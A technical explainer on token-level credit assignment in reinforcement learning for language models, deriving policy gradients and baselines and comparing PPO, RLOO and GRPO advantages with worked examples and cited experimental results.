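# Token-Level Credit Assignment in PPO, GRPO and Leave-One-Out Estimators for Language Models

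## One reward, many tokens: what credit means

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions produced a result that arrives only at the end. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman et al., 2015) cites a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky for the term. In a language model, the actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model writes one at a time, and the result is a score for the finished text. A response to an easy arithmetic word problem takes around 500 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. The training algorithm usually receives a single number for the whole response, whatever its length.

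Reinforcement learning uses that number in a loop. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a scorer rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make text like the high-scoring responses more likely. In the setting of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. For mathematics and code, it is often a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both kinds of score are outcome rewards, written R, meaning a single number for a finished response.

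The weights, however, affect the text only through the probability of each next token. An update therefore needs a number for every token, called its credit, that sets how strongly to push the token's probability up or down. The outcome reward alone does not determine these numbers.

### State, value and advantage

We write x for the prompt and y for the response, which has tokens y_1, ..., y_|y|, where |y| is its length. The state s_t is the prompt plus the response tokens before y_t, so s_1 is x. The policy π is the language model treated as a probability distribution over next tokens, and π(y_t | s_t) is the probability of writing y_t in state s_t.

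The value V(s_t) is the expected outcome reward if the current policy continues from s_t. If the reward is 1 or 0, this is the probability that the response will turn out correct. Researchers can estimate it by stopping a response partway, letting the model finish it many times, and taking the fraction that are correct. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this at several points in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. In one solution, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated value dropped by 0.992 after that claim, from near-certain success to near-certain failure. In a counting problem, a correct step raised the estimated value by 0.430.

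The advantage A_t compares a token with the alternatives the policy might have written in its place. It is the expected reward once y_t is on the page, minus the value of the state before it:

A_t = E[R | s_t, y_t] − V(s_t)

A token's advantage is positive if the token is better than the policy's average choice in that state, and negative if it is worse. The advantage depends on the policy, so the same token in the same text can have a different advantage later in training. For example, a mistake lowers the expected reward only slightly if the model usually corrects it, but much more if the model never does.

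### From expected reward to an update for each token

Training tries to raise J, the average reward of the responses that the policy samples. For one prompt,

J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y)

where the sum runs over every possible response. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest. The reward of a given text does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities contribute:

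∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

Nobody can add up a term for every possible response. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π gets round this, because it turns the sum into an average over responses drawn from the policy:

∇J = E[ R ∇log π(y | x) ]

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Hence

∇J = E[ Σ_t R ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ]

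This is REINFORCE, the oldest form of the policy gradient. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) follows the same route and then builds the later algorithms on it. To use the formula, we sample responses, score them, and adjust each token's log-probability in proportion to R. Every token in a response gets the same weight, including tokens that had no effect on the outcome. The estimate is still correct on average, but with a finite number of samples it varies widely from one batch to the next.

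### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward to reduce that noise. Take any baseline b(s_t) that may depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens but not on the token y_t itself. Its average contribution to the gradient in state s_t, with a running over all tokens in the vocabulary, is

Σ_a π(a | s_t) b(s_t) ∇log π(a | s_t) = b(s_t) Σ_a ∇π(a | s_t) = b(s_t) ∇1 = 0

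The first step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π again and moves b(s_t) outside the sum, which is valid only because b(s_t) is the same for every a. The second step follows because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting b(s_t) from R therefore doesn't change the expected gradient.

The baseline can even be random. Han and Hu (2026) state in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that a baseline for a whole response must be independent of that response, given the prompt. The rewards of other, separately sampled responses to the same prompt meet this condition, but a baseline that includes the response's own reward does not.

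The natural choice is b(s_t) = V(s_t), which gives token t the weight R − V(s_t). One more step removes the luck of whatever came after the token. Averaged over all the ways the policy might continue once y_t is on the page, R becomes E[R | s_t, y_t], and the weight becomes the advantage:

∇J = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ]

Schulman and colleagues note that this choice gives nearly the lowest possible variance. But nobody knows the true advantages of a language model's tokens, so every practical algorithm must either estimate them or work without them.

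### Advantages are changes in value

Two features of text generation simplify the advantage. Writing a token leads to exactly one next state, the old text with that token at the end. And the reward arrives only after the last token. The expected reward once y_t is on the page is therefore just the value of the next state, so

A_t = V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

For the last token, R takes the place of the next value. Adding up the advantages along a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains is

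A_1 + A_2 + … + A_|y| = R − V(x)

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls R − V(x) the credit budget. On a prompt the model solves nine times in ten, a correct response has a budget of +0.1 and a wrong one has a budget of −0.9. A single token's credit can exceed the budget as long as other tokens offset the excess, as happens when a response goes wrong and then recovers.

The identity fails once something other than the model affects the text. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) proves it for deterministic environments and shows that random ones need an additional term. The paper uses the example of a lottery, where the winner's choice of numbers was no better than anyone else's and the draw accounts for the whole prize. Similarly, when a model searches the web or runs code, the page or program output that comes back can change the chance of success, and no token the model wrote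 deserves credit for that change. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a fixed reference model, also complicates the sum when it enters as a small reward at every token. The rest of the derivation holds in both cases.

### A three-token example

Suppose a response has only three tokens and earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

- Token 1 is filler and changes nothing.
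- Token 2 begins a good method or a bad one, each with probability 1/2.
- Token 3 is the answer, correct with probability 0.8 after the good method and 0.2 after the bad one.

Before anything is on the page the value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The filler leaves it at 0.5. The method moves it to 0.8 or 0.2, and the answer settles it at 1 or 0. The advantages are the differences:

| Method | Answer | Probability | A_1 (filler) | A_2 (method) | A_3 (answer) | Sum = R − V(x) |
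|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | correct | 0.4 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| good | wrong | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| bad | correct | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| bad | wrong | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The good method gets a credit of +0.3 even when the answer after it is wrong, because choosing that method made a correct answer more likely. The blame for the wrong answer goes to token 3, since the model would have answered correctly from that point four times in five.

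The same example shows how much noise a baseline removes. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of choosing the good method and controls nothing else. At even odds, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to this weight is +0.5 if the model picks the good method and −0.5 if it picks the bad one. The exact gradient of the expected reward is 0.15.

If the token's credit is R, a single sampled response gives an estimate of +0.5, 0 or −0.5, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.1025. Subtracting the baseline V(x) = 0.5 makes the estimate either +0.25 or −0.25, which keeps the mean at 0.15 and reduces the variance to 0.04. With the true advantage, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 after the good method and −0.3 × −0.5 after the bad one, so it is always 0.15. This requires knowing the advantage exactly. Errors in an estimated advantage add variance and can also shift the mean away from 0.15.

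### One action per token, or one per response

So far each token has counted as an action. The entire response can instead count as one action, with the prompt as the state. In both cases ∇log π(y | x) is the sum of the token gradients, so a response-level advantage of R − b multiplies every term of that sum. In the example, with b = V(x), all three tokens of a response with filler, good method and correct answer get an advantage of +0.5, whereas the token view gives them 0, +0.3 and +0.2. With exact values, the two views agree on the expected gradient but differ in the noise around it. The token view also requires the algorithm to estimate a value for every prefix of the response, while the response view requires one baseline per prompt.

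*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for the response view, which treats the whole response as a single action. Only complete responses receive rewards, and each next state is just the previous text plus the chosen token, so the paper argues that modelling partial texts adds complexity but no information. It also argues that noise in the gradient estimates should matter less than in robotics or games, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step.

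Their experiments compared two methods fairly directly. One treated each token as an action and used a learned baseline for each state. The other treated the whole response as a single action and subtracted a running average of past rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge instead of humans, the response-level method beat reference texts in 70.7% of comparisons on a summarization task, and the token-level method did so in 70.4%. On a dialogue task, the response-level method won 37.9% and the token-level method 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with another.

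These margins are small, and the two methods also used different baselines, so the result supports "no worse" more firmly than "better". The responses were also short. In the last of those settings, the reinforcement-learning methods averaged between about 16 and 61 tokens per response, whereas a reasoning model might write thousands of tokens and make a single decisive mistake among them.

The opposite complaint is that equal credit is too crude. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes it as "effectively treating every step as equally responsible for the outcome". Both views are used in practice. Lambert presents PPO with a learned value model as the standard example of the token view, and groups RLOO and GRPO under the response view.

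When a training step samples several responses to one prompt, we write y_i for the i-th response, R_i for its reward and A_(i,t) for the advantage used for its t-th token. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second model, the critic, alongside the policy to predict V(s_t). It computes a separate advantage for each token from the reward and the critic's predictions. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) trains no critic and gives every token of y_i the same advantage, R_i minus the mean reward of the other responses to the prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also gives every token of a response the same advantage, but it subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including R_i, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

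## Leave-one-out and group-relative advantages

RLOO and GRPO have no critic to predict V(x), the policy's average reward on prompt x, so they estimate it from the rewards of a group of G responses to that prompt.

### The leave-one-out baseline

For every token of y_i, RLOO's advantage is the response's reward minus the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses:

A_(i,t) = R_i − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_(j≠i) R_j

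The other G − 1 responses are independent samples from the same policy, so their mean reward is an unbiased estimate of V(x), and subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The estimate is noisy when the group is small. If the reward has variance σ², the advantage has variance σ²(1 + 1/(G − 1)). The baseline therefore adds a third to the variance in a group of four, but less than 2% in a group of 64.

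Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used this baseline on the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find a short tour through a set of points. Their network wrote a tour one point at a time and received a score only for the finished tour, much as a language model does for a response. The baseline is "free" because the samples used to compute it also supply gradients. On problems with 20 points, they found that drawing several samples per problem required less data to reach the same performance as two single-sample methods. Sampling without replacement, so that no tour came up twice, improved performance further, but such samples are not independent and need extra weights to correct for this. RLOO for language models uses independent samples. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions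 by Sampling Without Replacement*, credit the baseline's formula to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende.

Ahmadian and colleagues applied the estimator to preference tuning of language models in 2024. Their R_i is the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for the whole response. They also point out that in a group of two, the advantages are R_1 − R_2 and R_2 − R_1, so the update raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards.

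### The group-relative advantage

The AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), as a version of PPO without the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the last token while the critic must be accurate at every token. GRPO replaces its predictions with the statistics of the group:

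A_(i,t) = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

DeepSeek used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens for each question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). These figures compare the model before and after training, so they show that GRPO works but don't measure how much the choice of advantage contributed.

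*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant of GRPO in which a trained model gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step. GRPO normalizes each step score using the mean and standard deviation of all the step scores in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose one response has step scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and another has 0.3 and 0.1. The normalized scores are about 1.26 and 0.63 for the first response and −0.63 and −1.26 for the second. Tokens in the first response get 1.90 in step one and 0.63 in step two, and tokens in the second get −1.90 and −1.26. This variant distinguishes between tokens in different steps, but only because the step scores provide information that an outcome reward lacks.

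### Where the reward enters the loss

With one outcome reward per response, the reward affects the update only through the advantage. RLOO minimizes

L_RLOO = −(1/G) Σ_i A_i Σ_t log π(y_(i,t) | s_(i,t))

where A_i is the advantage shared by all tokens of y_i. The optimizer treats A_i as a constant. It is outside the sum over tokens, so it multiplies every token's log-probability equally.

GRPO maximizes an objective with more parts. Write ρ_(i,t) for the importance ratio, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Then

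J_GRPO = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min[ρ_(i,t) A_(i,t), clip(ρ_(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_(i,t)] − β KL_(i,t) }

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which GRPO puts in the loss instead of the reward. The division by |y_i| is length normalization. A_(i,t) still has the same value at every t. In the first update after sampling, all the ratios equal 1 and the gradient, leaving out the KL term, is

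(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t A_(i,t) ∇log π(y_(i,t) | s_(i,t))

In its own run, DeepSeek made only one update after each round of sampling, so it used this gradient and clipping had no effect.

The rule for computing advantages and the loss that uses them are separate choices. *OR Else* (2026) notes this and replaces GRPO's clipped loss while keeping its advantages. Lambert observes that an implementation could also combine RLOO's advantage with PPO's clipping. The methods a paper calls "GRPO" and "RLOO" may therefore differ in several ways at once.

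### A group of four

If only the first of four responses to a prompt is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the group mean is 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.5625 for the first response and 0.0625 for each of the others. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Leave-one-out (RLOO) | Divided by standard deviation (GRPO) |
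|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.73 |
| y_2 | 0 | −0.25 | −1/3 | −0.58 |
| y_3 | 0 | −0.25 | −1/3 | −0.58 |
| y_4 | 0 | −0.25 | −1/3 | −0.58 |

For y_1, the other three responses all scored 0, so the leave-one-out baseline is 0 and the advantage is 1. For y_2, the others scored 1, 0 and 0, so the baseline is 1/3. If y_1 has 500 tokens, GRPO gives each one an advantage of 1.73, whether it is part of the key idea or a comma.

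The last column uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G before taking the square root. Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. In each column, the advantages of the one correct response and the three wrong ones add up to zero.

### Including a response's own reward only rescales the gradient

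The group mean includes R_i, so it depends on y_i and breaks the rule for a harmless baseline. The damage turns out to be trivial. Write b_i for the leave-one-out baseline. The other rewards add up to (G − 1) b_i, so the group mean is

(R_i + (G − 1) b_i) / G

Subtracting this from R_i gives

R_i − mean = R_i − R_i/G − ((G − 1)/G) b_i = ((G − 1)/G)(R_i − b_i)

The centred value is therefore (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out value for every response in the group. In the example, the factor is 3/4, which turns 1 into 0.75 and −1/3 into −0.25. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof with the factor on the other side of the equation. It also proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation and by the response length.

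Including R_i in its own baseline subtracts R_i/G from the advantage. The average of R_i ∇log π(y_i | x) is the policy gradient, so this scales the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction. The expected update is half as large as it should be in a group of two and about 98% as large in a group of 64. Raising the learning rate makes up the difference as long as every prompt gets the same number of responses. If G varied between prompts, the factor would vary too, and prompts with small groups would count for less.

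### Why the standard deviation is different

The factor (G − 1)/G is fixed before sampling, but the standard deviation depends on the rewards and differs from prompt to prompt. If the reward is 1 or 0 and a fraction p of the group is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In a group of 16 with eight correct responses, dividing by it doubles the advantages. With only one correct response, it multiplies them by about 4.1. No single learning rate can undo both factors, so the division changes how much each prompt counts in the total update. Liu and colleagues call this a bias towards prompts that are very easy or very hard. They note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but typically over a whole batch, so that the advantages for every prompt are divided by the same number. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise concludes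 that the standard deviation, and not the baseline, separates GRPO's objective from RLOO's.

The division also discards the size of the reward differences within a group. With two responses and unequal rewards, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1. If a reward model scores the responses 2.01 and 2.00, the update is the same as if it had scored them 5 and −5, whereas RLOO's advantages are ±0.01 in the first case and ±10 in the second. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it has little effect unless the rewards are almost identical.

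Normalization does at least limit the advantages. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that none can exceed √(G − 1) in absolute value, however extreme a reward is. The correct response in the group of four reaches this limit, since √3 is 1.73. In a group of 64, a lone correct response would get an advantage of 7.9.

Some researchers defend the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as an adaptive step size, in an analysis that assumes one correct answer per question and a simplified, log-linear policy. Lambert argues that if a model almost always fails on a prompt, its few correct responses may be the most useful training signal available, and that removing the division reduces their weight. On both accounts, the division changes the relative weight of prompts in a way that can be useful.

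### Groups with equal rewards

If all four responses are correct, the group mean is 1 and every centred value is 0. The leave-one-out values are also 0, and so are GRPO's advantages, because the small constant in the denominator prevents a division of zero by zero. All of these values are also 0 if all four responses are wrong. Such a group contributes no gradient from the task reward, however many tokens the model generated, though it may still contribute one from a KL penalty. With a critic, four correct responses still have a positive credit budget as long as the critic predicts a value below 1.

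Equal rewards are common when a checker returns only 1 or 0. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, all G samples in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a prompt that the model solves either 99% or 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 give no signal. Larger groups make this less likely but take more compute to sample.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept growing during training. Fewer prompts in each batch therefore contributed to the gradient, which became smaller and noisier. To fix this, DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which draws extra prompts and discards any whose responses are all correct or all wrong until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. In the experiments, a batch held 512 prompts with 16 responses each.

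Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five changes the researchers made to GRPO. They added it last, so its effect on plain GRPO could be larger or smaller. The extra sampling need not slow training much, because in many systems the longest responses in a batch determine how long generation takes. The run with dynamic sampling also reached the same score sooner than the run without it.

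If the model never produces a correct response to a problem, it cannot learn to solve that problem from an outcome reward under any of these estimators, with or without filtering. Dynamic sampling discards such prompts and uses the computation for others, which shifts training towards problems that the model sometimes solves.

### The case for RLOO over PPO

PPO was the standard algorithm for preference tuning in 2024, when Ahmadian and colleagues argued that most of its components were unnecessary for that task. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Within each setting, all the reinforcement-learning methods used the same reward model. The percentages below are how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response from the dataset.

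| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 responses per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 responses per prompt | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, whole response as one action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| REINFORCE, each token as an action | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
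| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RAFT fine-tunes the model on only the best response in each group. DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points in win rate. Even REINFORCE with each token as an action beat PPO, by 3.2 to 20.3 points according to Ahmadian and colleagues, although the win rates in their table give 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3. RLOO with four responses also beat REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as the baseline, by 6 to 9 points. This supports the leave-one-out baseline, but RLOO also learned from more responses per prompt.

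The largest margins over PPO deserve some suspicion. In the Llama dialogue setting, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for token-level REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, and a 16-token reply will often lose that comparison. The researchers also tried three learning rates for RLOO and only two for PPO. A better-tuned PPO might have narrowed the gap, though PPO also did worse than RLOO in both Pythia settings.

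#### Taking PPO apart

Two further experiments tested parts of PPO. One varied λ, which controls how much generalized advantage estimation relies on the critic. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction for the current state, so the critic acts only as a baseline. At λ = 0, the advantage is the difference between two successive predictions, and errors in the critic can bias the update. The researchers tried values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 with Llama on the dialogue data, and the reward fell with each decrease in λ. They concluded that pretrained models have little need to accept bias in exchange for lower variance. An inaccurate critic would produce the same pattern, so this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

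The other experiment removed clipping. Training went equally well or slightly better without it, and clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch. The policy had little chance to move far because the researchers took only two gradient steps on each batch of responses. The *DAPO* experiments used 16, so a low clipping rate in one setup is weak evidence about the other.

#### Reward noise and KL penalties

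RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons with equal numbers of responses. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to RLOO's use of every response, and they tested the idea by making the ranking of responses less reliable. First they added random noise to the reward model's output, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. Reward fell for both methods, but it fell far more for RAFT at the two higher noise levels. A noisy score can easily change which response ranks first, and RAFT then trains only on the wrong response, while RLOO still uses the other scores.

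Next, the researchers compared RLOO and RAFT at different KL penalties, using Pythia on the dialogue data with two responses per prompt. At a coefficient of 0.1, the two methods' policies drifted equally far from the reference model, but RLOO's earned more reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT's policy earned less reward than RLOO's and drifted further. Neither test included PPO or GRPO, so the results compare learning from all responses with learning from only the best, and do not show how RLOO ranks against those two methods. The researchers list as a limitation that they did not study what happens when a policy exploits errors in its reward model.

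All of these experiments tuned models to human preferences using short responses, within a context of 512 tokens. Researchers have since used RLOO on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning. For example, *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems with 32 responses per prompt and a leave-one-out baseline. But it used RLOO throughout and compared ways of representing the model's reasoning, so its results do not show whether RLOO also outperforms PPO on long solutions.

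## Whether giving every token the same credit is a mistake

RLOO and GRPO give every token of a response the same advantage, a practice called uniform credit. Many researchers regard it as a flaw. They argue that only a few tokens in a long response decide whether it succeeds, yet training on a correct response also reinforces its filler and any wrong turns that the model recovered from. They conclude that the model learns more slowly or picks up bad habits. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a model may take several wrong turns before it reaches the right answer, and that training then reinforces each of them.

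Some evidence suggests that few tokens matter. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) masked one short span of a solution at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct answer. They classed 10.9% of 13,737 spans as critical. Another 3.5% were distractors, meaning that masking them made the correct answer more likely. They also cite VinePPO, a PPO variant whose developers found that most reasoning tokens do not change the chance of success. However, masking measures something different from the advantage. A calculation that the model gets right every time may be essential to the answer, yet its advantage is close to zero because anything else the model might have written there would have worked as well.

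The weak point of the complaint is the step from equal advantages to reinforced filler.

### Why filler averages out

In the three-token example, a baseline of V(x) = 0.5 gives the filler token a credit of +0.5 in a correct response and −0.5 in a wrong one. Half of all responses are correct, and the filler doesn't affect which ones, so its average credit is 0, which is its true advantage.

The good method gets +0.5 in the 80% of cases where a correct answer follows and −0.5 in the other 20%. Its average credit is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is again its true advantage. The standard deviation is 0.4, so the noise in a single response is larger than the signal.

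The answer token's credit is wrong even on average, but this does not change the expected gradient. After the good method, a correct answer always gets +0.5, although its true advantage is +0.2, and a wrong answer gets −0.5 instead of −0.8. Both are 0.3 too high because the good method had already raised the value by that amount. An error that is the same for every token the model might write in a given state acts as a baseline, so its effect on the gradient averages to zero.

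This holds for any response. The advantages of its tokens add up to R − V(x), so the credit that token t receives is

R − V(x) = (A_1 + … + A_(t−1)) + A_t + (A_(t+1) + … + A_|y|)

The first bracket equals V(s_t) − V(x), which is fixed before the model writes y_t and therefore acts as a baseline. The second bracket averages to zero over the policy's possible continuations, so only A_t remains in the expected gradient. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar split and calls the other tokens' contributions "aliased credit".

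The credit for the wrong turns Karpathy describes averages out in the same way. A wrong turn gets positive credit in responses that recover from it and negative credit in those that do not. If a wrong turn lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5, its average credit is 0.3 below the average for that state, and training makes it less likely.

Giving every token the same credit therefore makes the gradient estimate noisy but does not bias it. The argument requires responses sampled from the current policy and a baseline that either does not depend on the response or, like the group mean, only rescales the expected gradient. Length normalization and dividing by each group's standard deviation do change the expected gradient, but they are separate choices from equal credit.

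### How the noise grows and shrinks

A longer response has more tokens that receive noisy credit, and they all contribute to the same update. The credit on each token does not get noisier as responses get longer. If the reward is 1 or 0, for example, its variance is at most 0.25 at any length.

Suppose the response in the example gains 500 more filler tokens, each an even choice between two interchangeable words. Suppose also that a single weight sets the log-odds of all these choices and of the choice of method. The exact gradient is still 0.15, because the filler has no effect on the reward. But the variance of an estimate from one response rises from 0.04 to about 31.3, so the standard deviation is 5.6, or 37 times the gradient. If each token were credited with its true advantage, the filler tokens would get zero credit and the estimate would always be 0.15.

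Averaging over N independent responses divides the variance by N. In this example, reducing the standard deviation to 0.15 takes about 1,400 responses. That is a lot for one prompt but not for a training step. The *DAPO* experiments used 8,192 responses per batch, which reduces the standard deviation of an average by a factor of about 90.

A real model has billions of weights, and different tokens push them in different directions. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the variance of a response's gradient is proportional to its length, assuming that every token contributes about equally and correlations between tokens are negligible. The paper checks this with 128 responses generated by Qwen2.5-7B to one mathematics question. The squared distance between each response's gradient and the average gradient grew in proportion to the response's length.

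This noise may cause training to collapse. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare its growth to a random walk. They report that models often improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse when gradients suddenly grow much larger, which they attribute to high variance. They propose a separate baseline for each position in the response. Each baseline averages the group's rewards, giving more weight to responses whose tokens have produced large gradients up to that position. With this method, groups of 4 responses matched the performance of groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens. The method does not try to identify which tokens caused a success, so the result suggests that a better baseline can remove much of the harm without finer credit assignment.

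Khandoga and colleagues tested finer-grained credit more directly. They trained three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and multiplied each token's advantage by a weight based on the masking scores. For comparison, they tried random weights and inverted weights, which favour the least important spans.

| Model | Uniform credit | Weighted by importance | Random weights | Inverted weights |
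|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The figures are percentages of test problems solved after 500 steps, averaged over three runs. Importance weighting gains about one point, and only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at the final step. On average, the weighted runs needed only 100 to 225 steps to reach the final accuracy of the uniform-credit runs, though each step took 32–74% longer. Weights that depend on the token also change the expected gradient, so lower noise may not be the reason for these gains.

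### When the reward is a sum of hidden token rewards

A reward for a whole response may combine separate merits, such as a clear opening and a sound final step. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) present the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, which states that training on the total reward gives the same expected gradient as training on each token's own reward. The theorem assumes that the total equals the sum of the unknown token rewards, possibly with a discount factor that shrinks later ones.

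The proof reuses the baseline argument. Ideally, token t would get credit only for rewards from position t onwards, because it cannot affect earlier ones. The total also includes the earlier rewards, but they are the same whichever token the model writes at t, so they don't change the expected gradient. If the hidden rewards are 1, 0 and 2, the third token gets a credit of 3 instead of 2, but any other token in that position would also have got 1 too much.

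The paper concludes from this that PPO, GRPO and RLOO are all capable of "token-level modeling", which it defines as having an unbiased policy gradient. This does not mean that any of these algorithms can identify the token that earned the reward in a particular response. The assumption about the sum also matters, because if a reward model gives no credit for a good step, the total omits that step's reward, and training follows that score.

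The paper's formula for GRPO leaves out normalization by length and by standard deviation, so the theorem does not cover how these normalizations affect the expected gradient.

The paper favours PPO on noise because a good partial solution is more likely to succeed than a bad one, so a baseline that depends on the state should leave less variance than a single baseline for each prompt. The researchers conjecture that PPO could outperform GRPO and RLOO if its critic starts out accurate enough. They also propose TRePO, which replaces the critic with extra completions sampled from selected points in a response, and uses them to estimate how the expected reward changes between those points.

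### Does an outcome reward force equal credit?

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes uniform credit as a fundamental failure of GRPO. The paper correctly proves that an outcome reward without discounting gives every token of a response the same advantage, which follows directly from how GRPO defines the advantage.

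The paper's explanation for the equal advantages is less convincing. The derivation starts with R − V(s_t), the advantage estimate with an ideal critic, and then replaces V(s_t) with V(x) at every position, on the grounds that all the states share the same prompt. But the value changes along a response. In the three-token example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the good method, so an ideal critic would give the tokens of a correct response advantages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 with the same outcome reward. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage because it uses one baseline per prompt, but the paper concludes that the outcome reward is the cause.

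#### The rank of the gradient

The same paper reports that GRPO's updates are confined to very few directions. The researchers trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. Every 50 steps, they stacked each response's contribution to the gradient as a row of a matrix and computed the matrix's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions the rows cover. The rank stayed near 2 for all three group sizes. They attribute this to uniform credit, together with the advantages in a group adding up to zero.

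An effective rank of 2 is the maximum for a group of two, so the rank has not collapsed. The result for larger groups is more interesting, but the experiment did not compare it with a method that uses per-token advantages. Each response adds one row to the matrix whether or not its tokens share an advantage, so uniform credit does not lower the maximum rank.

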